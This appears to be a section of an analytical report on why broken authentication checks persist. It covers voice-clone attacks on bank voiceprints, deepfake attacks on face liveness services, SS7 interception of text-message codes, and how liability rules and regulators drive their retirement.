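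The 2021 contest was harder. The best detector had an error rate of 1.32% on speech sent through telephone systems, but 15.64% on a separate collection of compressed deepfakes, many made from unfamiliar recordings.

Hong and colleagues ran a modern detector on that 2021 collection and reduced the error rate to 4.59%. The detector's error rate was 0.83% on fakes from the three cloning systems it had trained on and 24.84% on fakes from eight newer systems. The test on newer systems used only 326 clips, but the gap is too wide to be sampling error. Detectors have become much better at catching fakes from 2021, but banks have to catch fakes made with current systems.

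People also call their banks from noisy places such as trains and kitchens. Background noise raised the same detector's error rate from 0.83% to 16.24%, and training on noisy speech reduced it to 2.55%. Developers can prepare a detector for noise in advance, but preparing one for a synthesiser that doesn't exist yet is harder.

Even the best of these rates would cause trouble on a real telephone line, because nearly all callers are genuine. Suppose a bank takes 100,000 calls, ten of them from fraudsters with synthetic voices. A detector with an error rate of 0.83% on both kinds of caller catches almost all ten fraudsters but also flags about 830 genuine customers. One with an error rate of 24.84% catches seven or eight fraudsters and flags about 24,800 genuine customers. A bank could use the first detector to decide who gets an extra question, but the second would be nearly useless.

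### Banks adopt the voiceprint

Barclays' investment wing replaced security questions with voice recognition in May 2013, after phasing out the questions over several months, according to Robertson's *Barclays substitutes voice recognition for security questions in banking call centers*. The software checked customers' voices while they talked to staff. The Australian Taxation Office introduced voiceprints for callers in 2014. In South Africa, Investec's private bank started using voice checks in May 2015 and Absa followed that December, according to Biometric Update's *Absa Bank deploys voice biometrics for phone banking transactions*.

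The technology then spread from wealthy clients to the general public. HSBC announced its British service in February 2016. That August, Barclays enrolled all its telephone customers automatically and let them opt out (ITPro, *Barclays replaces passwords with voice authentication for telephone banking*). Britain's tax authority, HMRC, started collecting callers' voiceprints in January 2017. Two years later, the UK's data protection regulator ordered HMRC to delete about five million of them because it had not obtained proper consent. The order concerned privacy and did not end the voice check.

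Banks had reasonable motives for using voice checks, since customers forget passwords and criminals can buy the answers to security questions. But the security claims that accompanied the launches did not address the 1999 results. A Barclays executive told customers that each person's voice is "as unique as a fingerprint", but differences between people's voices don't prevent a machine from imitating one. FF News reported that Santander's system analysed over 100 characteristics of the voice and could even detect a recording played over the telephone, but a synthesiser doesn't need to replay a recording of the customer saying the phrase.

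For about a decade the omission did little harm, because copying a particular customer's voice convincingly still took skill and fraudsters had an easier route in purchased passwords. By 2026, commercial services were cloning voices for about $0.73 to $645 each, according to Hong and colleagues.

### Tests on live services

The first widely reported failure involved a human imitator rather than synthetic speech. In May 2017 the BBC reporter Dan Simmons opened an HSBC account and enrolled in its Voice ID service, and his non-identical twin, Joe, phoned the bank and imitated him. The system rejected Joe seven times and accepted him on the eighth attempt. Joe could see the balance and recent transactions but could not withdraw money. HSBC replied that twins have similar voiceprints, and that Voice ID had cut fraud significantly and was more secure than PINs and passwords.

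Allowing eight attempts is generous, but retry limits often are. For the bodily traits that NIST still accepts, Temoshok and colleagues require a delay of at least 30 seconds between attempts after five consecutive failures, and a block only after 50. If the system has a liveness check, the delay starts after ten failures and the block after 100. Someone in Joe's position could still have made an eighth attempt under those limits, although the rules also require a physical device that belongs to the customer.

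In February 2023, Joseph Cox, a reporter for the technology site Motherboard, used a synthetic copy of his own voice to get into his account at Lloyds Bank. He also had to give his date of birth, and some earlier calls had failed. Lloyds said that its voice check, Voice ID, was optional and more secure than asking customers for information they know, and that the bank used several layers of protection. It also said it had not seen criminals use a synthetic voice against its customers.

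The following month, a *Guardian Australia* journalist used a cloned voice and a customer reference number to get into their own account with Centrelink, the welfare agency. About 3.8 million Centrelink clients had voiceprints at the time, and more than seven million people had registered theirs with the Australian Taxation Office.

In June 2023 Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner of the University of Waterloo reported attacks on voice checks that included detectors for fake speech. Their synthetic voices, altered to escape detection, beat the weaker systems up to 99% of the time within six attempts. Against Amazon Connect, a commercial call-centre service, they succeeded 10% of the time with a single four-second sample and more than 40% of the time in under 30 seconds. These figures are consistent, since five independent attempts at 10% each give a 41% chance of at least one success. A bank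 that counted only first attempts would therefore underestimate the risk from repeated ones.

The Lloyds test gives the best date for the practical exploit because it involved a real bank account and cost almost nothing. By that date the exploit lag is 24 years, twice as long as SHA-1's. The exploit could arguably be dated to August 2018, when two researchers from the software company Salesforce demonstrated synthetic speech that passed a Microsoft speaker-recognition service. That would shorten the lag to 19 years.

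Both figures overstate how long the assumption held up under pressure, because hardly any banks used the check for the first 14 years. The lag is ten years if counted from Barclays' adoption in 2013. The reporters had an advantage over criminals, since they copied their own voices and knew their own personal details.

### A person who trusts a voice

Newspapers often report voice cloning as one kind of fraud, but criminals may use it to fool either software or a human listener, and only attempts to fool software are evidence about voiceprint checks.

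The largest recent case is the fraud against Fideuram, the private-banking arm of Italy's biggest bank, Intesa Sanpaolo. In February 2026, Fideuram's chairman received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Intesa's chief executive and asked for urgent help with a foreign transaction. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) reports that a caller with the cloned voice of a senior lawyer then confirmed the request. The chairman told the finance department to make the transfers, and €95 million left the bank, mostly to accounts in China and Hong Kong.

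The chairman knew the lawyer personally and believed the voice was genuine, according to Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026), which draws on an investigation by the newspaper *Corriere della Sera*. Emails that appeared to come from the law firm supplied the account details. Neither report mentions voice-comparison software. A voiceprint check on the chairman would not have helped, because the chairman really did give the finance department the instruction.

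Fideuram quickly noticed irregularities in the transfers and alerted banks and authorities abroad. It recovered about €53 million, and Reuters reported that about €36 million was still missing, which leaves about €6 million unexplained. Fideuram and Intesa declined to comment.

Kamel and colleagues cite three frauds as proof that criminals now exploit weaknesses in voice authentication once demonstrated in the laboratory. In 2019 criminals used a cloned voice to persuade a British energy executive to transfer €220,000. In 2020 criminals used one, with forged emails, to take about $35 million through a bank in the United Arab Emirates. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup sent $25 million after a video call with synthetic colleagues. The fakes deceived people in all three cases, so the cases show that criminals use convincing cloned voices, but not that criminals have beaten voiceprint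 software.

No well-documented case exists of a thief using synthetic speech to pass a bank's voiceprint check, though such a case would be hard to spot. When an impostor passes the check, the bank records a successful call from the customer. A customer who later disputes a payment may not know how the thief got in, and the bank has little reason to publish how it happened.

### Who has stopped, and who has not

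In March 2024, OpenAI publicly described a model that could copy a voice from a 15-second sample, and urged the phasing out of voice authentication for bank accounts and other sensitive information. In July 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference that accepting a voiceprint was "a crazy thing to still be doing" and that AI had "fully defeated" it, according to Associated Press' *Sam Altman says financial industry faces a massive 'fraud crisis'* (2025). Altman was in a good position to know what the models could do, but he also co-founded a company that sells a rival way to prove identity, based on scanning people's eyes.

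"Fully defeated" overstates the measured results. The copies in the 2026 experiment failed between 17% and 57% of the time, and the Waterloo voices usually failed their first attempt against Amazon's service. But a check that accepts even one copy in ten offers weak protection for an account whose owner has given interviews or posted videos.

NIST's ban followed the same month. Temoshok and colleagues state that voice comparison "SHALL NOT be used", while they still permit face comparison with a liveness check. They give no separate reason for singling out voice, but telephone voiceprints would have been hard to use under their other rules anyway. When a central computer does the comparing, it must authenticate the microphone or device before capturing the sample, but a bank's telephone line has to take calls from any handset.

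Amazon also announced that it would end support on 20 May 2026 for the voice-identification feature of Amazon Connect, the service that the Waterloo researchers had tested. Amazon may have had commercial reasons, so the decision doesn't necessarily reflect on the feature's security, but call centres that used it had to find an alternative.

| Check | First academic break | Practical exploit | Exploit lag (years) | Documented abuse | Retirement, and whom it binds | Retirement lag (years) |
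|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voiceprint | 1999 | February 2023 | 24 | No well-documented case | July 2025, US federal agencies | 2 |
| | | | | | Not yet, banks | More than 3, censored |

The retirement lag for voice checks at federal agencies is shorter than it was for DES, MD5 or WEP. NIST can forbid a method on paper in a single sentence, and few federal systems depended on voice checks as heavily as banks had depended on DES.

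The rule doesn't cover banks, and no public register lists which ones still use voiceprints. Notices and rulings show that some do. In a decision published by June 2026, the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service describes voice recognition software as one way Halifax, part of Lloyds Banking Group, can verify its customers. The ombudsman left the choice of security systems to the bank's commercial judgement and thought it reasonable for Halifax to decline to discuss them.

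Some institutions are only now adopting voice checks. Piedmont Advantage Credit Union, an American lender, told members in *PACU to Implement Voice ID Authentication Soon* that Voice ID would arrive at the beginning of 2026, about six months after NIST's ban. The credit union presented it as a secure way to verify identity that would replace security questions and passwords on telephone calls.

Other banks are adding protections to their voice checks. Community First Bank's *Your voice is unique* tells telephone customers that they now need a security code and gives voice cloning as a reason. *Voice cloning e banche* (Il Sole 24 Ore, October 2026) covers the safety of voice recognition and the countermeasures banks use against improper access.

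Companies that sell voice security also say the threat is serious. McConvey (2026), in *Deepfakes are overwhelming businesses unprepared to deal with AI threat*, reports a claim by one such company, Pindrop, that 93% of business leaders fear they are unprepared for deepfakes and that many still rely on outdated tools. Pindrop has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells newer tools. The figure measures worry, not how often a voiceprint check accepts a copied voice.

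Banks mainly defend voice checks by arguing that a voiceprint is better than a password or a security question, and they may still be right. Criminals buy stolen passwords by the million, whereas a voice attack requires a recording of each victim, a telephone call and usually some personal details. HSBC made this argument in 2017 and Lloyds in 2023, but neither published figures that would let an outsider test it. The argument has weakened over time, because copying a voice has become cheaper and stolen personal details are as easy to buy as before. How long a bank finds it convincing also depends partly on who pays when a copy succeeds.

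## Are face and liveness checks following the same course?

NIST bars voice comparison but still lets federal agencies check faces, as long as they also use a liveness check. Software can copy both faces and voices, so the argument for treating them differently is mostly that a service that checks faces may be able to tell whether a real camera took the pictures it receives, whereas a bank's telephone line takes calls from any handset.

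### What each step takes on trust

Companies use remote face checks mainly when someone opens an account. The customer photographs an identity document, takes a selfie or a short video, and sends both to the company or its contractor. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) describes software that then checks whether the document is genuine, whether the selfie shows the person on the document, and whether that person was physically in front of the camera.

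Each of these decisions relies on an assumption about the camera. The document software assumes that the customer photographed a physical card, not an edited image of one. The matching software, like voiceprint software, gives a good copy a good score. The liveness software looks for signs of paper, screens and masks. Passive versions examine only the picture, while active versions prompt the customer to perform an action, such as blinking or turning their head. Both usually assume that whatever the video shows was in front of a camera.

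An attacker can exploit that trust in two ways. A presentation attack puts a fake in front of the camera, such as a printed photograph, a screen or a mask. An injection attack bypasses the camera and feeds false video directly into the system.

Face unlock on a phone also compares faces but relies on a different security assumption. The manufacturer chose the camera, often added infrared or depth sensors, and keeps the face data on the phone. When a banking app uses the phone's own face check, the bank normally receives no picture. Instead, a match lets the phone sign a message with a secret key stored inside it, and the bank verifies the signature. An impostor therefore needs the customer's phone as well as a copy of the customer's face.

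A remote service may have no information about the device sending it video, and an attacker can try thousands of customers' accounts from home. Temoshok and colleagues therefore recommend that login systems compare faces on the user's device.

Checks on the device can fail too. In November 2017, about a week after Apple's iPhone X went on sale, the Vietnamese security company Bkav released a video of a mask unlocking one and said the materials cost about $150. Nobody is known to have used such a mask in a crime. In July 2021 Microsoft fixed a flaw in Windows Hello, its face login for PCs, which had accepted pictures from external cameras without verifying them.

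### Breaks in 2009, 2016 and 2022

In February 2009, researchers from Bkis, the Hanoi laboratory that later became Bkav, showed at a security conference that photographs could pass the face login on Lenovo, Asus and Toshiba laptops. The laptops were already on sale, so this was a practical exploit as well as a laboratory result.

Vendors added liveness checks, and in August 2016 Xu, Price and two colleagues at the University of North Carolina defeated those too. In *Virtual U*, they built digital copies of volunteers' faces from photographs and tried them on five commercial face-login products. Copies made from high-resolution photographs passed all five, according to Motherboard. Copies made from social media pictures passed four, with success rates of 55% to 85%, as ID Tech Wire reported. The researchers concluded that any system relying only on colour pictures and camera movement would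 be vulnerable and would need another source of verifiable data.

*Seeing is Living?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tested remote liveness checks that other companies build into their own apps. It covered six large vendors, most of them leading suppliers in China, and did not name them. The researchers assumed an attacker with a single photograph of each victim. Fake videos passed the basic video check at every vendor that offered one. With the most successful type of fake, the pass rate was at least 40% at each of these vendors and more than 90% at the weakest.

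Asking customers to speak or move did little to stop the fakes. Some vendors have customers read out random digits, and at one of these vendors the fakes passed more than 60% of the time. Others ask for head movements, and the fakes passed up to 80% of the time. One vendor advertised that it checked whether the speaker's lips matched the digits, but its service accepted videos in which the lips did not move.

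Two of the vendors also ran software to detect deepfakes. One vendor's software accepted about 60% of the videos made with one kind of forgery but only 37% of genuine videos. The genuine videos came from a research collection with varied lighting, which may have lowered their acceptance rate, but the software still let through most of the forgeries of that kind.

Li and colleagues also tested apps that used these services and found most of them vulnerable, so the study counts as a practical exploit. The vendors confirmed the findings, and one announced that it was taking part in a deepfake detection project. The percentages are from 2022, and the products have probably changed since then.

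| Check | First academic break | Practical exploit | Exploit lag (years) | Documented abuse | Retirement | Retirement lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop face login | February 2009 | February 2009 | Less than 1 | No well-documented case | No clear date | Unknown |
| Face login with a camera-only liveness check | August 2016 | August 2016 | Less than 1 | No well-documented case | Not yet | More than 10, censored |
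| Remote liveness service | 2022 | 2022 | Less than 1 | 2021 at the latest | Not yet | More than 4, censored |

The exploit lags are short because the researchers tested commercial products from the start. The 24-year lag for voice reflects both the difficulty of the attack and the years researchers spent testing laboratory systems.

### Confirmed frauds

Criminals beat a remote liveness service before the academics published their work. Li and colleagues mention a group that used deepfakes to get past a Chinese government face check and issue false tax invoices totaling $76.2 million. Prosecutors in Shanghai had made the case public by early 2021. The unpaid tax would have been less than the invoices' face value.

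In August 2023 Hong Kong police announced the arrest of six people over a scheme that used eight stolen identity cards to make 90 loan applications and open 54 bank accounts. Police said the group used deepfakes at least 20 times to fool face-recognition programs.

In Shanghai and Hong Kong the fakes fooled software, whereas the confirmed voice frauds fooled people.

A criminal may not need to copy a face. In a case about unemployment benefits claimed during the pandemic, US prosecutors said the defendant had passed the checks of ID.me, an identity-verification company, using forged driving licences with other people's names and the defendant's own photograph. The selfie showed a live person and matched the document, so only the document check failed.

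Banks also report suspected cases to the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network. In November 2024 the agency said that reports of deepfakes had been increasing since 2023, and that many involved altered identity documents. Banks file these reports on suspicion, whether or not the attempt worked, so they are weaker evidence than the two police cases.

Vendor statistics are even weaker evidence. iProov, a British company that sells face checks, reported that one type of face-swap attack rose 704% from the first half of 2023 to the second. The company benefits when customers worry about such attacks, and the figure doesn't show how many attempts succeeded.

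### How well do liveness checks work?

Independent laboratories have run several tests of liveness software, nearly all of them on presentation attacks. In the largest, NIST ran 82 algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 attack images and 21,000 genuine ones (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023, *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*). The algorithms were passive and worked from the picture alone.

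They set each algorithm's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of genuine pictures, then counted how many attacks it missed.

| Type of impersonation attack | Lowest share of attacks missed by any algorithm |
|---|---|
| Printed photograph or screen, edges visible | 0% |
| Printed photograph or screen, edges out of view | 0.5% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% |
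| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% |

NIST kept some of the attack types secret because most developers couldn't detect them. The best algorithm would have had to reject 20% of genuine users to catch 99% of type 4 attacks.

The table overstates how well a single product would do. It lists the best of 82 algorithms for each attack, but no algorithm was best at all of them, and a bank usually buys one product. However, Ngan and colleagues found that adding together the scores of four of the better algorithms beat the best single one on every impersonation attack, and a careful buyer could do the same.

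The US Department of Homeland Security has tested complete products with volunteers. In its first demonstration, 660 people tried 21 liveness systems, and testers made more than 1,200 presentation attacks. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that four systems stopped every attack. The median system missed 2% of the attacks that used screens or printed photographs, and the worst missed 88%.

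The median active system accepted genuine users 85% of the time, while the median passive system made no errors with them. Active systems failed 20% of users aged 46 and over, compared with 9% of younger adults.

In the department's next round, in 2025, only one of 12 passive systems met the required standard for stopping attacks. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* identifies it as the American company Paravision's product, which missed 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. Three of the six active systems met the standard, including one that stopped every attack but wrongly rejected about 6% of genuine users. The products differed between the two rounds, and the attacks may have too, so the results don't establish a decline.

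Lighting also affects how often these checks reject genuine users. In September 2024, Howard and colleagues, including a Homeland Security official, had 634 volunteers photograph themselves on three models of phone. They then ran the pictures through nine commercial passive systems, which the vendors had set to reject about 1% of genuine users. A system passed if it rejected no more than 3% on its worst phone. Seven passed in office lighting with staff helping, four when an app took the picture automatically, and one in dim light. The system whose results varied most rejected nobody in office light and 66% of iPhone users in dim light.

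Howard and colleagues' statistical model predicts that a typical system would reject 1.4% of genuine users in office light, 2.8% with automatic capture and 5.4% in dim light. The study didn't test attacks. But a bank turning away one customer in twenty will be tempted to loosen the threshold, and the system would then miss more attacks than it did in the laboratory.

### The weakest step

A liveness check protects an account only if the steps around it work, and Homeland Security found that the quality of those steps varied widely. Software is good at matching faces. In the 2025 round, 10 of 16 matching systems met every minimum standard, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. In the earlier demonstration, most systems rejected more than 99.99% of randomly chosen impostors, but impostors who shared the victim's demographic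 traits got through ten times as often.

Document checkers did much worse, and none of the seven in the 2025 round was reliable. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* describes one that accepted 13.8% of fake documents, and another that rejected more than 97% of genuine documents but still accepted over 10% of fakes.

NIST's rules for opening accounts remotely have the same imbalance. They allow software to accept one forged document in ten, but only one mismatched face in 10,000. The service must also check the customer's details against official or other credible records, but a fraudster who has stolen a real person's details can pass that step. Someone who puts their own photograph on a forged licence, as the defendant in the ID.me case allegedly did, can then pass the face check with their own face.

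### Rules for the camera

The rules for presentation attacks are fairly strict. Temoshok and colleagues recommend that login systems accept no more than 7% of these attacks, and their volume on identity proofing, which covers opening an account, requires that limit. The limit counts only attacks that the whole system accepts, so it is not quite the same measure as the miss rates in the NIST evaluation.

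As with voice checks, repeated attempts raise the odds of success. If each attempt had an independent 7% chance, at least one of ten would succeed about 52% of the time. But attempts with the same mask or picture are not independent, because whatever led to its detection once will probably do so again.

The rules took longer to cover injection attacks. Xu and colleagues warned in 2016 against relying on camera pictures alone, and the previous major version of NIST's guidelines appeared in 2017. The July 2025 version, which took nearly four years to write, added controls for injection attacks and forged media (NIST, 2025). The guidelines now require services that open accounts remotely to use technical controls that make it more likely that the video came from a genuine sensor, and to examine everything they receive for signs of forgery (Temoshok et al.).

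The rules set no maximum acceptance rate for injected video. According to them, liveness checks offer some protection against injection but are "not sufficient to address all possible cases". For opening accounts, the rules recommend but do not require the strongest measure, cryptographic proof that the phone or its camera is genuine.

In November 2024 the European Committee for Standardization published a separate technical specification, CEN/TS 18099, for testing whether a product detects injected biometric data. Laboratories now evaluate products against it. Identomat, an identity-verification company, has a High-level certificate that covers its iPhone software but not its software on other devices.

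In the United States, a company that wants to show it follows NIST's rules can apply to the Kantara Initiative, a non-profit that certifies identity services. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reports that Kantara published its criteria for opening accounts in March 2026 and for logins in July, including criteria for detecting injection. Companies certified under the old rules can wait for their next assessment, held every three years. A service that passed in early 2026 could therefore stay certified until 2029 without any assessor checking its defences against injection.

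iProov (2025) argues that most products can handle basic presentation attacks but very few can detect injected video. That is a sales pitch, since iProov sells injection detection. The claim is hard to check, because NIST left injection out of its 2023 evaluation and Homeland Security's published results cover presentation attacks.

### Are faces a few years behind voice?

The history of face checks has a good deal in common with that of voice checks. Better matching did little to stop copies of faces, and random prompts failed too. Detectors of fake faces also struggle with unfamiliar forgeries. In 2025 Nuria Chandra and colleagues tested publicly available detectors on deepfakes that had circulated online in 2024. They reported that a standard accuracy measure fell by 50% for video and 45% for images compared with older benchmarks. Most of those deepfakes were not attacks on face checks,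 but a liveness service that relies on spotting deepfakes has the same problem.

Criminals have demonstrably fooled face-check software since at least 2021, so by that measure face checks are further along than voice checks. If face checks followed the same course as voice, NIST would probably bar remote face comparison soon.

The case against that forecast is that a phone can use a secret key, built into its hardware by the manufacturer, to sign a statement that the device and the app are unmodified. A forger would then have to extract the key or defeat the phone's protections, as well as produce a convincing face. Part of the check would then depend on a calculation that is hard to do, and such checks have generally lasted longer than those that depend on something being hard to imitate. Phones can also add infrared and depth measurements, the kind of extra data that Xu and colleagues wanted.

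A signed statement proves that the phone is genuine but not whose it is, so an attacker can still point a genuine phone at a mask or a screen. The defence would still be a real improvement, because it would force attackers back to these presentation attacks, which the best products stop at least 98% of the time in tests and which someone has to carry out physically.

The bigger difficulty is that many customers lack a suitable phone or use a web browser on an old laptop. A service that refuses them loses customers and may shut out people who are entitled to benefits. If it accepts them through a weaker route, attackers will use that route, as they do when websites fall back on reCAPTCHA v2.

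The comparison with voice fits some face checks much better than others. A website that accepts video from any webcam is nearly as vulnerable as a bank's telephone line, and fraudsters have already beaten such checks in confirmed cases. Face checks done on the phone itself have held up well, with no documented wave of fraud using copied faces since the iPhone X appeared in 2017. Remote services that require a genuine phone fall somewhere in between, and there is little public evidence about how well they work.

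Some of that evidence exists but is not public. Under NIST's rules, a service must publish the results of its face-matching tests. It must also record how many forged images and videos its detection software missed, but it has to share those figures only with organisations that rely on its checks and ask for them.

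## Why do broken checks stay in use, and what removes them?

Banks still accept voices that software can copy, and websites still show puzzles that software can solve. Login codes sent by text message are a good case for studying why, because nearly every stage from discovery to removal has a date. Researchers published the weakness in 2014, thieves used it in 2017, and in 2025 and 2026 bank regulators in a few countries ordered banks to stop using the codes.

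### Text-message codes

A bank that texts a six-digit code assumes that only its customer can read messages sent to the customer's number, and that the customer will type the code only into the bank's own website or app. The second assumption is weak because, as Temoshok and colleagues explain, nothing in a typed code ties it to one login session. A fake website that receives the code can therefore pass it on to the real one.

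The first assumption depends on SS7, the signalling system phone companies use to pass calls and texts to one another, which largely trusts anyone connected to it. BornCity's *Internet banking heist via SS7 UMTS vulneribility in Germany* dates public knowledge of the flaw to 2014. In April 2016 researchers demonstrated it on the phone of US congressman Ted Lieu, with his consent. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers exploited SS7 flaws to empty Germans’ bank accounts*, the founder of the security company Lookout said at the time that the average person need not worry about most of these attacks.

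Nine months later, criminals redirected texts meant for some German customers of the operator O2 Telefonica and used the codes in them to withdraw money from the customers' bank accounts. The company told a newspaper that the attack came from a foreign operator's network in mid-January 2017 (The Hacker News, 2017). The thieves already had the victims' usernames and passwords, according to WIRED, so only the codes still protected the accounts. Until then, such attacks had typically been limited to governments and surveillance contractors, according to *We Were Warned About Flaws in the Mobile Data Backbone for Years* (2017).

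NIST proposed phasing out text codes in a 2016 draft of its login rules. The final version, published in June 2017, instead labelled them "restricted", and the 2025 edition by Temoshok and colleagues keeps that label. It applies only to codes sent over the telephone network. An agency that uses them must offer an unrestricted alternative, warn users about the risks, include those risks in its risk assessment, and write a migration plan in case NIST stops accepting the codes. The plan needs no end date. Temoshok and colleagues expect the risks to grow but say some public services still need the method. They ban sending login codes by email, partly because a password alone may open the mailbox.

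Bank regulators went further. In 2024 Singapore's major banks agreed to stop using one-time codes for logins within three months, but only for customers who had activated a digital token, according to Gulf News' *Countries phasing out SMS OTPs for online banking security*. Banks in the United Arab Emirates began phasing out text and email codes in July 2025 and had until 31 March 2026 to finish. Khaleej Times' *No more OTPs* (2026) reported that, shortly before the deadline, the banks said most customers had already switched. Husain's *UAE banking explained* still described the banks as "phasing out" the codes after the deadline, so the change may not have been complete.

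In the Philippines, the central bank gave institutions until 25 June 2026 to replace texted codes for high-risk transactions. The deadline applies only to institutions that handle more than 75 million pesos of online transactions a month, according to Newsbytes.PH's *BSP deadline for stronger digital banking authentication takes effect* (2026). These institutions may still text a code to confirm that a phone number belongs to a customer.

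| Check | First academic break | Practical exploit | Exploit lag (years) | Documented abuse | Retirement, and whom it binds | Retirement lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-message codes | 2014 | April 2016 | About 1 | January 2017 | March 2026, UAE banks | 10 |
| | | | | | June 2026, larger Philippine institutions, high-risk transactions | 10 |
| | | | | | Not yet, US federal agencies | More than 10, censored |

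The 2016 demonstration targeted the phone network, not a bank login. Dating the exploit from the thefts instead would shorten the retirement lags by less than a year.

India has not retired texted codes. Its central bank's rules, in force since 1 April 2026, require two independent factors for most digital payments and list a texted code as an acceptable factor (Reserve Bank of India (2025)).

### Who pays when a check fails

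A bank has less reason to replace a weak check if its customers bear the losses. Old evidence on cash machines supports this. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, wrote in 2001 that American banks had to prove a disputed withdrawal was genuine, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the burden of proof fell on the customer. Banks in those three countries grew careless and suffered waves of fraud, while American banks spent less on security and lost less.

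Under modern rules, who bears the loss depends on whether the customer authorised the payment. In the United States, Regulation E caps a consumer's loss from an unauthorised electronic transfer at $50 if the consumer reports a stolen card or code within two business days. The cap rises to $500 after that, and a consumer who ignores a bank statement for 60 days can lose more. Carelessness doesn't raise the cap. The bank therefore usually pays if a fraudster uses a cloned voice to get past its software. If the fraudster uses that voice to persuade the customer to send the money, the payment is generally authorised and the customer bears the loss.

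The EU has a similar division. A Polish bank had refused to refund about €700 taken by a phisher because it thought the customer grossly negligent. On 15 October 2026 the EU's top court ruled that the bank must refund the money first and can then try to recover it by proving gross negligence, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Payment services* (2026). Customers still bore €84 million, or three-quarters, of the €112.7 million lost to payment fraud at providers in Ireland in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Irish Central Bank Calls for Payment Safeguards as Fraud Losses Rise* (2026).

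Since 7 October 2024, Britain has required banks to reimburse most consumers who are tricked into authorising a domestic transfer, up to £85,000 a claim, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost equally. Victims got back nearly nine-tenths of eligible losses in the first months. Still, UK Finance, the banks' trade body, counted about 12% more money lost to such scams in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier, despite fewer cases. The scheme has clearly changed who pays, but it is unknown whether it has changed which checks banks use. Because it mostly covers cases where a person was fooled, it puts little new pressure on banks to replace voiceprint software.

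The best evidence that liability gets companies to replace a check comes from American stores. From October 2015, the card networks made whichever side had not adopted chip cards, the store or the card issuer, pay for counterfeit-card fraud in stores. Visa counted 392,000 merchant locations that accepted chips in September 2015 and more than three million by the end of 2018.

Other liability rules may not push banks away from weak checks. In India, issuers must fully compensate customers for losses on transactions that broke the rules, but a bank can use text codes and still comply. In the Philippines, banks are liable for scam losses unless they have carried out prescribed controls, according to Commsrisk's *Philippines to Phase Out SMS OTPs for Bank Transactions*. The central bank's circular lists voice recognition among the accepted replacements for text codes because, it says, bodily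 traits "can be difficult to replicate or steal". NIST barred voice comparison two months after the circular. A Philippine bank could therefore replace text codes with voiceprints and still meet its obligations.

Europe's next rules are broader. The negotiators' deal makes payment firms cover customers' losses if their fraud prevention is inadequate (European Parliament's *Payment services deal*). It also makes a bank refund consumers tricked by a fraudster posing as that bank. The refund rule doesn't cover scams by callers who pose as a relative or a police officer, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026). Governments adopted the text by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026, according to Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026), and Parliament's final vote is due on 14 December. The regulation applies 21 months after it enters into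 force, so evidence of its effect is at least two years away.

Liability can't fully explain why banks are slow to replace broken checks. American banks have paid for most unauthorised transfers since long before 2017, and many still send text codes. A bank that loses $2 million a year to intercepted codes may reasonably keep using them if replacing them would cost $10 million and lead to many calls from locked-out customers.

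### Replacements, partners and locked-out customers

The lack of a replacement explains only part of the delay in retiring broken cryptography. NIST had published SHA-256, the usual successor to SHA-1, by 2002, three years before the first attack on full SHA-1. Shops had a better option than WEP from 2003 but kept using WEP for years. A replacement is necessary, though, and CAPTCHAs still lack one for visitors whom background scoring can't classify.

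The number of parties that must act together matters more. After the 2008 MD5 forgery, a single company could within hours stop most new MD5 certificates from being issued. No single company could repair SS7, because it connects networks around the world, and the thieves in the German case got in through a foreign network. Removing text codes is easier than fixing SS7, because a bank can switch its own customers to an app.

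On 26 November 2026 the Bank of Israel told banks and card companies to examine alternatives to text codes, years after the national cyber agency had warned about them. NEWSru.co.il's *Банк Израиля требует от кредитных компаний изменить механизмы подтверждения сделок* (2026) describes two obstacles to replacing them. Israeli card companies are separate from the banks, and probably few customers have installed the card companies' apps. Ultra-Orthodox Israelis don't use smartphones. A working group of officials from the central bank, the police and the communications ministry had concluded in April that nothing would change without government intervention.

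The Netherlands has the same problem without the religious rule. ING has required customers to use its app to approve payments through Wero, an online payment service, since October 2026, and Triodos no longer gives new customers a separate login device by default. In a survey of 3,830 members of a Dutch consumer group's panel, 86% wanted a full alternative to apps for important services, according to Pospěch in *Banky tlačí klienty do aplikací. EU chystá ochranu pro lidi bez smartphonu*. These members probably want alternatives more than the average customer does.

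Arthur Cox, an Irish law firm, summarises the agreed text of the EU's new payment rules as requiring login methods that are free and don't depend solely on a smartphone. Pospěch adds that banks may still charge for the device, and that the requirement doesn't cover customers who chose an app-only service. A European regulator that wanted to copy the UAE's ban would therefore have to make banks supply something else, such as a card reader.

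### Who can set an end date

In the cases below, a body with power over the users set a deadline, and the change then took between a few months and a little over two years. Text codes survived for a decade, and for most of that time no bank regulator had set such a deadline.

| Check | Who could force the change | Their leverage | Order to deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-1 certificates | A few browser makers | They could warn visitors away from a website | 2014 to early 2017 |
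| WEP in shops | The payment-card industry | It set the conditions for accepting cards | October 2008 to June 2010 |
| Text codes, UAE banks | The central bank | It licenses the banks | July 2025 to March 2026 |
| Text codes, larger Philippine institutions | The central bank | It supervises them | May 2025 to June 2026 |
| Bank voice checks | Each country's regulators, separately | They supervise the banks | No common date |
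| CAPTCHAs | Each website, or its vendor | It can remove or change the puzzle | No common date |

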